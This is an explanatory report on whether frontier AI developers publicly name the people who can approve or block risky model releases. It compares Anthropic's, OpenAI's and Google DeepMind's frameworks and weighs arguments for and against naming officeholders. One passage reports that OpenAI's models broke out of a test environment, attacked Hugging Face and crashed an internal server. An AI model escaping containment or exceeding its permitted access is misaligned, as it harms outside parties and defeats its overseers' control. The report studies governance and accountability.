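# Public Disclosure of Who Holds Safety Decision Authority at AI Developers

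## Safety decision roles and what it means to disclose who holds them

Disclosing who holds safety decision authority at a frontier AI developer means telling the public which people can approve or block the training or release of a model that might cause severe harm. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. They publish long documents on how they judge whether a model is safe enough. The documents refer to officers, committees and "governance functions" but mostly don't name who holds these roles.

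### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Companies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules.

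Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The developer picks the harms it worries about, defines the capability level at which a model could contribute to each, tests its models against those levels, and adds safeguards when a model reaches one. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards during development as well. These rules may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building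 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

No test settles by itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes that finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concedes that the company's assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic relies on judgment even more. Earlier versions of its framework listed the controls that future, more capable models would need. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops such lists as too rigid and focuses instead on what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is contained. Someone then has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and who decides matters more when a framework relies less on fixed limits.

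This is the main reason frameworks create designated safety roles. A designated safety role is a post or committee to which a safety framework gives a task in deciding on training, release or safeguards. The officeholder is the person who holds the role at a given time. More mundanely, someone also has to interpret the rules, hear from staff who think the company has broken them, and argue for the safety budget. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does all of this, is responsible for carrying out the policy, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it.

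### Four kinds of task

Some roles carry decision authority, which is the power to approve a step or stop it. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and send it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Under Anthropic's policy, those two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it.

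Other roles are advisory. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal committee that reviews the evidence on a model's risks and recommends safeguards and next steps. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI adds that its leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation.

Overseeing means watching other people's decisions and stepping in if necessary. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and require reports from management, and the framework allows the board to reverse a decision.

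Coordinating roles bring together the work of several teams. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI had its Preparedness team collect recommended safeguards from the security, policy and other teams and compile them into regular reports for the SAG. The team could shape what the decision-makers read but had no decision to make itself.

A role's title is a poor guide to which of these tasks it carries, and the verb a document uses to describe the role can be a poor guide too. OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for "overseeing" the framework's design and implementation, but the group only advises on whether to release a model. A role's task can also change with circumstances. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the directors, normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. But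 if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much the same risk anyway, Anthropic requires the board and the trust to approve the report themselves. Readers therefore need the procedure as well as the list of posts to know who can stop a model. A later section compares the procedures with practice.

### Five things a developer can disclose

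"Transparency" about a safety role can refer to at least five pieces of information, and a developer can publish any one without the others.

1. That the role exists. Anthropic does this when it commits itself to maintaining the position of RSO and lists the duties.
2. Who holds it. Public naming is publication of the officeholder's name by the developer itself. In OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the company named the chair of its board's Safety and Security Committee, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and three other members. Its framework contains no such list for the SAG.
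3. When the holder changes, or when nobody holds the post. OpenAI has published the rule that SAG members serve one-year terms and that the chair is expected to rotate. From this an outsider can infer that the membership turns over, though not that it changed last month.
4. To whom the holder reports. A safety officer whose pay and promotion depend on the head of product is in a different position from one who answers to the board. Anthropic promises staff that they can take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. That reveals a little about the lines below the RSO and nothing about the line above.
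5. Which decisions the holder made. A company's decision and an officeholder's decision can differ, and companies usually publish the former. OpenAI undertakes to give the public its reasoning for deploying a major model, while its employees may request a summary of what the SAG recommended. Someone outside the company can read why OpenAI released a model and still not know whether its own advisers were in favour.

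Suppose that a fictional company, Tern Labs, publishes a framework under which "the Model Risk Officer, or a delegate, reviews every frontier model before release". The public now knows that the role exists, but not that the officer is a former security engineer who reports to the head of product. In February she advises against releasing a model, the chief executive releases it anyway, and Tern announces, correctly, that the model has gone through its review. On 3 March she moves to another team. Nobody takes over until June, and in the meantime a product manager signs the reviews as her delegate. A reporter hears about the gap from a former employee and publishes the story on 3 September.

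Everything Tern published was true, but it disclosed only the first item on the list and withheld the other four. The delegate is a realistic detail, since OpenAI's chief executive can designate someone else to make the final decision on a release.

The episode also illustrates three terms. A reassignment, like the officer's, is a move to other work within the same company, and it tends to be harder to spot from outside than a resignation. A vacancy is a period in which the role exists but nobody holds it, as from March to June. The disclosure lag is the time between a change of officeholder and the day the public could learn of it, which here was the six months from 3 March to 3 September.

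### Anonymous, empty, abolished and collective posts

When a framework contains a title and no name, at least four different situations could lie behind it.

| State of the post | What is going on inside the company | What an outsider would need in order to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | One person does the work, and colleagues know who it is | The name |
| Empty | Nobody does the work, or a stand-in does | The date the post fell vacant, and who is standing in |
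| Abolished | The company has dropped the task or divided it among other people | An amended framework, or a statement of where the task went |
| Collective | A committee does the work together | The members, and the rule by which they decide |

Each situation calls for a different response. If a committee makes the decisions, critics who demand an officer's name are asking for something that does not exist. If the post is vacant, the urgent question is who is doing the job in the meantime, and a name published six months earlier would mislead readers. If someone holds the post but has not been publicly named, the role may still be working well.

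In May 2026, OpenAI listed the Head of Preparedness, the post it created to lead work on catastrophic risks from its models, among those who may propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, an arrangement the company had not previously made public. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) includes both statements and reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, now worked on something narrower. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the team had been abolished, and hardly at all about who was doing what.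 Even if OpenAI's account is accepted in full, it does not make clear whether the post of Head of Preparedness was vacant, had been eliminated, or had in effect passed to Jain.

Google DeepMind's framework does not make clear what kind of body holds the authority. A model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds goes into external use only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, and Google DeepMind does not identify that function. It could be an executive, a committee, or several committees depending on the case. A member of GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the governance section leaves open who is responsible for which decisions and who can block a deployment. In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) states that a Launch Review forum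 at Google DeepMind approves model releases, which suggests that a group holds the authority. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that this forum is the "function" in the framework.

### Three positions on disclosure

Three views of what developers ought to disclose run through the sections that follow, where their supporters' reasons come in full.

The first view is that developers should publish the names of the people who can approve or block a dangerous model. On this view, these officeholders exercise power over people outside the company, so those outside should know who they are and learn promptly when an officeholder changes or leaves.

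The second position is that developers should publish only the role or committee. On this view, the public needs to know that a competent body exists, what it can do and how it decides. Who its members are is an internal matter, and publishing their names would mainly expose them to pressure.

The third is regulator-only disclosure, in which the developer gives the names to a public authority that does not publish them. The authority can then check that somebody holds the post and question that person after an accident, without making the employee a public figure.

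These positions reflect different expectations about three factual questions. One is whether outsiders learn who holds the roles even without a disclosure rule. If reporters and former employees reveal every vacancy within days, withholding names protects nobody and publishing them adds little. If that takes months or happens only by luck, a disclosure rule would change what the public knows.

It is also uncertain whether naming decision-makers changes their conduct. A named person might examine the evidence more closely, or might just become more careful about what they write down. Banking and other industries already name responsible individuals, so there is some evidence on this question.

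The last question is whether the named person has the final say. If a developer names its safety officer but the chief executive can overrule that officer, the developer has named an adviser, and people may blame the officer for an accident the officer had no power to prevent.

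## Which developers name their safety officeholders

As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names its safety officeholders in the framework that lists their posts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) a title and six duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists its safety posts by title. Both companies have named some of these people elsewhere. Anthropic's last known statement identifying the RSO is in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, names its chief executive and president.

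Most entries in the table are marked to show where the information came from. A "company statement" is something the developer published or told reporters through a spokesperson. A "press report" is based on a news outlet's own reporting. "Not found" means that the framework does not name anyone for that post. "Not checked" means that the answer may be in a document outside this comparison. Neither "not found" nor "not checked" is evidence that a post is vacant.

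| Developer and framework | Role or body | Name in the framework | Name elsewhere from the company | Name and date last confirmed | Does anyone hold the post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not found | Company statement | Jared Kaplan, 15 October 2024 | Probably, but the current holder is unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, same policy | Chief executive | Not found | Company statement | Dario Amodei, 26 October 2026 | Yes (company statement) |
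| Anthropic, same policy | Board of directors | Not found | Company statement, for two directors | Daniela Amodei (chair) and Dario Amodei, 26 October 2026 | Yes (company statement) |
| Anthropic, same policy | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not found | Not checked | Not checked | Yes (company statement) |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Not found | Not checked | Not checked | Yes, in May 2026 (company statement) |
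| OpenAI, same framework | Head of Safety Systems | Not found | Company statement, for a "head of safety" | Saachi Jain, August 2026 | Yes, if the two titles mean the same post |
| OpenAI, same framework | Head of Preparedness | Not found | Not checked | Dylan Scandinaro, August 2026 (press report) | Unclear (press report of a move to narrower work) |
| OpenAI, same framework | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Not found | Company statement | Zico Kolter (chair) and three others, 2024 | Current membership not checked |
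| OpenAI, same framework | Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Not found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026) | "The appropriate governance function" | The company does not identify the body | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
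| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### Anthropic's policy: a job description without a name

Anthropic has promised to appoint an RSO since the first version of its policy in 2023. Williams and Freund note that the promise remained in each revision up to version 2.2. Version 3.4 also includes it and describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff".

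Elsewhere, the policy gives the RSO powers beyond the six listed duties. The RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can also judge that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for an outside reader to assess it. Anthropic must then bring in an external reviewer if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

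The policy sets no qualifications or term of office for the RSO, and it doesn't stop the officer from holding another job at the company. "A designated member of staff" could be a co-founder or a middle manager. But the policy also promises that staff can complain to an executive who does not report to the RSO. This suggests that some executives do, so the officer is probably senior.

Anthropic is much more specific about outsiders. An organisation that reviews its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation may not have one either, nor may they have a family member, partner or housemate at Anthropic. It would be odd to demand all this of the RSO, who is an employee and may well own shares, but a reader of the policy can't tell from the title what interests the RSO has.

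Anthropic's staff almost certainly know who the RSO is, since the policy invites them to send the RSO complaints. The policy also requires that staff be able to take complaints about the RSO to a board member. Each Risk Report needs the RSO's approval, so if Anthropic followed its own procedure, an RSO approved its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The post therefore appears to be filled, though its holder is anonymous.

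Anthropic also keeps a web page where it promises to tell the public about "any developments" in the policy, and the entries are detailed. In October 2024 it admitted that one set of tests had finished three days late, and in May 2025 it recorded a change to a single footnote. In March 2026 it posted its internal rules on reporting breaches and protecting the staff who report them, a month after releasing them inside the company. Yet as of the page's 26 May 2026 update, no entry named the RSO, including the entry for 15 October 2024, the day Anthropic announced elsewhere that the post was changing hands.

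The policy's changelog doesn't name the RSO either. Its October 2024 entry records that Anthropic expanded the RSO's duties, but not that a different person would now carry them out. This is probably because Anthropic promises to log changes to the policy's text, and appointing a new RSO doesn't change the text, which names no one.

A more recent name might appear in Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework, the body of the August Risk Report, or the management section of the prospectus. This comparison does not cover those documents, so "not found" in Anthropic's rows refers only to the policy.

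### The handover of October 2024

Near the end of a long post about version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, would become Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). He would succeed Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer, who had held the role "over the last year". Anthropic said McCandlish had overseen the policy's first implementation and would remain chief technology officer.

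This was a fairly minor reassignment, since McCandlish stayed at the company and gave up only the less prominent of his two jobs. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the change if Anthropic hadn't chosen to announce it. Anthropic wrote that Kaplan "will serve" as RSO, so it probably disclosed the change with almost no delay, although the post gives no starting date. The post also omits the reason for the change and who Kaplan would report to as RSO.

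Both men already had senior public positions, so naming them revealed little that was private. But the title alone would not have shown readers that the person in charge of carrying out the safety policy also had a top science or technology job at the company. Some readers will find that reassuring, because such a person understands the models and has influence with colleagues. Others will see a conflict of interest.

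In the same post, Anthropic advertised a second position, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams whose work the policy depends on. Anthropic listed five of those teams, including one that assesses dangerous capabilities, one that builds safeguards for released models, and one that drafts the policy, but did not name their leaders. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't mention a Head of Responsible Scaling, so it doesn't show whether anyone was hired or whether the position still exists.

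Kaplan may still be RSO in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Nothing in these documents suggests that he has left the post, but the statement that he holds it is more than two years old. Anthropic has since issued seven further versions of the policy, and the post has changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the RSO could order a full round of tests on a model that had met neither of the usual triggers, which were a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) and six months of accumulated improvements. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that system of tests with periodic Risk Reports, and the RSO now shares the final decision on them with the chief executive.

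The voting arrangements in Anthropic's prospectus make the RSO's identity more significant. According to the cover, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Those votes do not extend to the election of the directores chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who make up a majority of the board. Anthropic described Kaplan as a co-founder in 2024. If he is still RSO, the officer who approves the company's Risk Reports is also one of seven people who together control most of the shareholder vote. The policy equally allows the RSO to be an employee further down the hierarchy, who would have less influence over the company and more to fear from it.

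The cover also identifies Dario Amodei as chief executive, so the public knows one of the two people who approve Risk Reports. It lists Daniela Amodei, the president, as chair of the board, which together with the trust has to approve some Risk Reports. Anthropic doesn't name the trustees on the cover, but describes their fields of expertise (AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise) and says they have no financial stake.

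### OpenAI: companies and job titles

OpenAI assigns responsibility for its *Frontier Governance Framework* to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's directors also oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but OpenAI doesn't name them in the document. The document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on who decides about deployment.

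The framework mentions individual posts mainly in its rules for amendments. The SAG, the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership may propose changes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board for oversight. The document does not name any of the people who hold these posts.

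OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. That rule would not reveal a new Head of Preparedness, because the framework's text would stay the same. If OpenAI abolished the post, the framework's list of people who may propose changes would be out of date, but the company would have to publish a correction within 30 days only if it considered the change material.

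The titles in the framework are also hard to match with the people named in the news. OpenAI called Saachi Jain "head of safety" in its August statement, while the framework lists a Head of Safety Systems. These are probably the same post, but the two titles don't rule out that OpenAI has several safety departments. The most recent name for the Head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, comes from The Next Web's August report. A later section covers turnover in that post.

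The SAG's membership is even harder to determine. The group was evidently active in May 2026, since OpenAI relies on it when recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and outside experts may advise it on whether a proposed release is safe. But the *Preparedness Framework* does not list the group's members or chair. Even an accurate list from another source could soon be out of date, because members serve one-year terms. Everyone who was on the SAG when the framework came out in April 2025 has since reached the end of a term, and OpenAI may have reappointed all of them or none.

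In 2024, OpenAI named Zico Kolter and three others as the members of its board's Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders can look up these four people's careers and other commitments, but they cannot do the same for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members OpenAI has not named. We have not checked whether the same four still serve on the committee.

### Google DeepMind and four other developers

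Google DeepMind doesn't identify its "governance function", so readers can't look up who chairs it. It may be the Launch Review forum. We have not checked whether Google publishes the names of that forum's members, or of the members of any safety councils mentioned in its model cards, the documents that accompany each release.

This report does not cover whether Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI name their safety officeholders. They may be more open or less open about this than Anthropic and OpenAI.

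### Patterns in the table

The evidence comes almost entirely from two companies, so it can't support claims about the industry. Within those two, a person's seniority is a better guide to whether their name is public than their safety task is. The confirmed names belong mostly to a chief executive, board members, and an RSO who was also chief science officer. The missing or uncertain names belong mostly to less senior people, such as the members of the SAG and the Head of Preparedness. A likely explanation is that companies have to present their most senior people to investors, customers and reporters anyway, in which case the pattern has little to do with any policy on safety posts.

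Both companies also take much more care to update their rules than the names of their safety officeholders. Anthropic's policy has a version number, an effective date and a changelog, so anyone can work out which rules applied on a given day. The only known public record naming its RSO is one paragraph in a 2024 news post. That paragraph was correct when Anthropic published it and may still be, but readers can't tell from the post. Nor can they tell from OpenAI's 2024 list of committee members whether it is still current.

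Anthropic announced its new RSO unprompted, alongside a new version of the policy, whereas OpenAI described Jain's reporting lines in August 2026 only in response to a press report.

Only the Head of Preparedness row includes a specific reason to doubt that anyone holds the post, and that reason comes from press reports about one person's work. The unnamed posts in the other rows could equally well be filled or vacant.

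## Arguments for publishing names and for withholding them

Critics of AI developers mostly ask for clearer safety roles, and seldom for the names of the people who hold them. Developers have said little in public about why they withhold names, and no one is known to have argued for some of the most obvious reasons. Weighing the two sides therefore means piecing together part of the argument from statements about other subjects, such as how a company should organise its safety staff.

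### What critics have asked for

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. It could not tell which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

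Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score on it was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. Governance was also the area where the typical company lagged furthest behind its peers' best practice. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

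A company could satisfy all of these critics by publishing a job title and a list of powers. The same goes for Williams and Freund, who suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals and require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They consider both steps fairly easy ways to increase accountability.

The closest thing to a request for names comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it restructured as a for-profit company with a public mission. The group wants OpenAI to disclose which directors it considers independent and who sits on the board committees reserved for independent directors. It also wants to know when and how the board's Safety and Security Committee has used its power to delay or stop a model. None of the group's eight requests concerns SAG membership.

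Most of the critics therefore do not go as far as calling for public naming. Anyone who does has to show what a name adds when a company has already described the position well.

### What a name adds

If a company publishes only a job title, outsiders cannot tell whether the post is filled. Publishing the name lets them check. In May 2024 OpenAI announced the original members of its Safety and Security Committee, including five senior staff besides the chief executive, Sam Altman. Eleven months later, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* found that only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs. Outsiders cannot check the membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in this way.

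Published names go out of date, and an outdated name is worse than none if it makes readers think an empty post is filled. That risk justifies dating each name and promising an update within a fixed number of days. It is a weak reason to withhold names, because a reporter can at least check whether the person named still holds the post.

Names also let outsiders look for conflicts of interest. After OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to its boards, Not For Private Gain noted that both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. It also identified Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, as the only director of the OpenAI nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the company the nonprofit oversees. Both findings required only a list of names and some public information.

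A company is badly placed to judge the conflict of interest that matters most for a safety post, which is between the public's safety and the company's revenue. It can screen its staff for conflicts, and it knows far more about their finances than an outsider, who would probably miss a share grant or a bonus tied to a launch date. Outsiders may find competence harder to judge than conflicts, because a career history shows whether someone has worked on biological weapons or computer security, but not whether they will stand up to a chief executive.

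People can also question an officeholder whose name they know. At the Musk v. Altman trial, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions and requests for data had caused delays many other times. He said the committee had met no pushback. His testimony remains some of the best public evidence that OpenAI's board-level oversight has had any effect, although it doesn't show which models the committee delayed or why.

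The testimony doesn't prove that public naming was necessary, because lawyers in a court case have ways of finding a witness whose name was never public. Reporters, researchers and customers have no such powers. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of its models. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* ended with the question of who does the estimating now and whether that person can stop a launch. OpenAI had not answered. Naming the officeholder makes an answer more likely because reporters could contact that person directly, though the officeholder might well refer them to the press office.

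Names would also let people compare what decision-makers approved with what happened next, as the incident Brockman was writing about shows. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that much of the AI industry uses to share models and code. In Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 21 July it disclosed the break-out. Outsiders can judge these decisions, but they don't know who made them, whether anyone in a designated safety role was consulted, or whether the same people are making similar decisions about the next model. The Next Web made a related point, that regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff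 could point to the company's Preparedness team after a decision.

Judging people by results can be unfair. Careful decisions sometimes end badly and careless ones often do no harm, so a single incident is weak evidence of anyone's judgement. A record of many decisions would be better evidence, but to build one, outsiders would need to know what the officeholder advised each time. Publishing only the name would let outsiders blame the officeholder without giving them this information.

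The last argument for publishing names is that concern for reputation may improve conduct. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes its index will put "reputational pressure" on companies to improve by making their practices visible and comparable. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Both sources are about companies, but the argument plausibly extends to individuals, because safety specialists need their reputations to find work at other employers, while thousands of people at a company share the embarrassment of a bad decision. However, an officer who expects blame for accidents and no credit for useful products could also become too cautious, or take more care over the paperwork than over the model. The experience of industries that already name responsible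 people is covered in a later section.

Publishing names could also help a company's own staff. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in April 2025 that details about safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company. The employee said they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or "who was working on it". An internal directory would solve this at least as well, so this is a fairly weak argument for making names public, but the account does suggest that colleagues don't always know who is responsible.

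### When many people make the decision

Perhaps the most natural argument for withholding names is that safety decisions are collective, so naming any one person misleads. OpenAI's executives have supplied much of the basis for this argument when defending how they organise safety work. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under the same leader as research. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". OpenAI changed its Preparedness team at the end of that month, and Brockman defended the change in similar terms. He said that the company's technical advances required more robust safeguards and that the new arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security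 and model development". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* relays the quotation from the Financial Times.

The argument for integration is that a company should place specialists in biology and computer security inside the teams that build its models, because those teams are usually the first to see what a model can do. A separate safety team learns this later, from other people's reports, and the launch may already have a date by the time it objects. The Next Web criticised the changes to the Preparedness team but conceded that a central risk team can become the place where warnings are filed and forgotten. It added that many security organisations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason.

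One further step turns this into an argument against naming. If a biologist, a security researcher and several engineers each contribute part of a judgement, publishing one name credits or blames that person for work that was mostly other people's. Neither Chen nor Brockman is on record as drawing that conclusion, and no one else is known to have argued for it.

Spreading safety analysis across teams changes who supplies the evidence, but somebody still has to permit the release. At OpenAI, that is the chief executive or a delegate. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities, and The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made that decision.

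Integration may even strengthen the case for naming. Critics of Chen's reorganisation argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. If they are right, the person who approves a model may also be under pressure to ship it, and outsiders have more reason to want to know who that person is. The argument that these decisions are collective is a reason not to publish one name as though that person had decided alone. A company can avoid giving that impression by listing everyone on the committee and explaining how it decides.

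### Blame without power

The scapegoat objection is the most serious one, though it also has no known advocate. Suppose a company names its safety officer but leaves the real power with its chief executive. The officer advises against a release, the chief executive goes ahead, and the model causes harm. Reporters look up who was responsible for safety and find the officer's name. Publishing the name has then helped the executives avoid blame without benefiting the officer.

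OpenAI's rules would allow this to happen to the chair of the SAG, since the company's leaders can overrule the group or decide without it. Safety titles at OpenAI also may not always have come with power. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, an early Head of Preparedness, was at one point the only person there with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion is accurate, the public would have learned from the names of Mądry's colleagues who had safety titles, but very little about who could stop a model.

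Supporters of naming can answer most of this objection by asking for more disclosure. If the company also names the person who made the final decision and publishes the officer's advice, an officer who objected can prove it. Anonymity also gives the officer little protection from a company looking for someone to blame, because the company knows the name and can release it after an accident, when doing so suits it best. But the objection holds against a company that names the officer and publishes neither the officer's advice nor the name of the person who overruled it. That officer would be better off anonymous. A later section examines how often the person with the title is the one who decides.

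### Harassment, pressure and poaching

Another argument without a known advocate is that naming people exposes them to harassment. Decisions about AI models can anger both people who think a release is reckless and people who resent a delay or a restriction on a product they use. The chief executive of a large AI company can expect the company to pay for security. A researcher serving a one-year term on an advisory committee may have no such protection, and probably didn't take the job expecting to become a public figure. The harm from being named would fall entirely on the researcher, while everyone else would each benefit only slightly.

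The danger of being named depends on the person. Naming a junior member of the SAG might put that person in more danger, but naming Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an approver of its Risk Reports does not add to the danger he already faces. A company could reduce the danger by leaving out contact details and publishing its list on a fixed date each year, so that a name doesn't first appear in the week of a controversial launch. Some risk would remain, which is a fair reason to treat committee members differently from the executive who has the final say.

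Investors, large customers or campaigners might also lobby an officeholder before a decision, which is harder to do if they don't know whom to approach. No developer is known to have made this argument either. The pressure people have complained about comes from employers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed claimed that their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals. Withholding a name from the public doesn't protect a worker from an employer who already knows it. Public naming might help a little, because outsiders would be more likely to notice if a well-known safety officer suddenly left.

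One argument for withholding names is that rivals could use a published list to recruit safety officeholders. A list might make recruiting slightly easier, but rivals seem to manage without one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run preparedness. The people who recruit for these jobs often come from the same small field as the candidates and can ask around. The departures that have worried critics of OpenAI happened without a public list of the SAG's members.

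### Scrutiny and rotation

Brockman came closer to giving a reason for withholding names when CNBC asked him about a run of executive departures. He complained that OpenAI is so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He wasn't talking about disclosure rules, but a company with this concern has an obvious motive not to publish a list that would turn each ordinary job change into news.

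People scrutinise OpenAI whether or not it publishes names, and they make more mistakes when they have less information. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally repeated the Financial Times report that the team was gone. After hearing from OpenAI, Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, so it isn't certain which version is right. A short notice from OpenAI at the end of July, describing the change and the new arrangement, would have let reporters debate the decision's merits instead of whether it had happened.

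OpenAI has also explained the SAG's one-year terms. In April 2025 its spokesperson told Obsolete that rotating the group's leadership was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". This seems sensible, because someone who has approved many models in a row may find it hard to see what is different about the next one, and a committee of newcomers wouldn't know why its predecessors set the limits they did.

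Rotation could be used to argue for anonymity. If the chair changes every year, a published name is soon out of date, and the public may come to treat a temporary chair as the owner of a permanent policy. OpenAI didn't make that argument. The same spokesperson named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, and said that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Rotation probably makes a dated list more useful. Agarwal had led the group for about two months in April 2025, so a one-year term would have ended around February 2026. Someone who reads the article now can't tell whether OpenAI renewed her term or appointed someone else, but a list updated once a year would show this.

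### Options between full naming and silence

A company can choose an option between publishing every name and publishing none. It could tell only a regulator, which the next section discusses along with the law. In the other options, described below, the company tells the public something.

| Option | Objections it meets | What outsiders still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Name only the chair | Harassment and poaching, for everyone but the chair | Check the other members for conflicts of interest |
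| Publish qualifications and reporting lines, but no names | Harassment and outside pressure, if the description is vague enough | Verify the description, or notice a vacancy |
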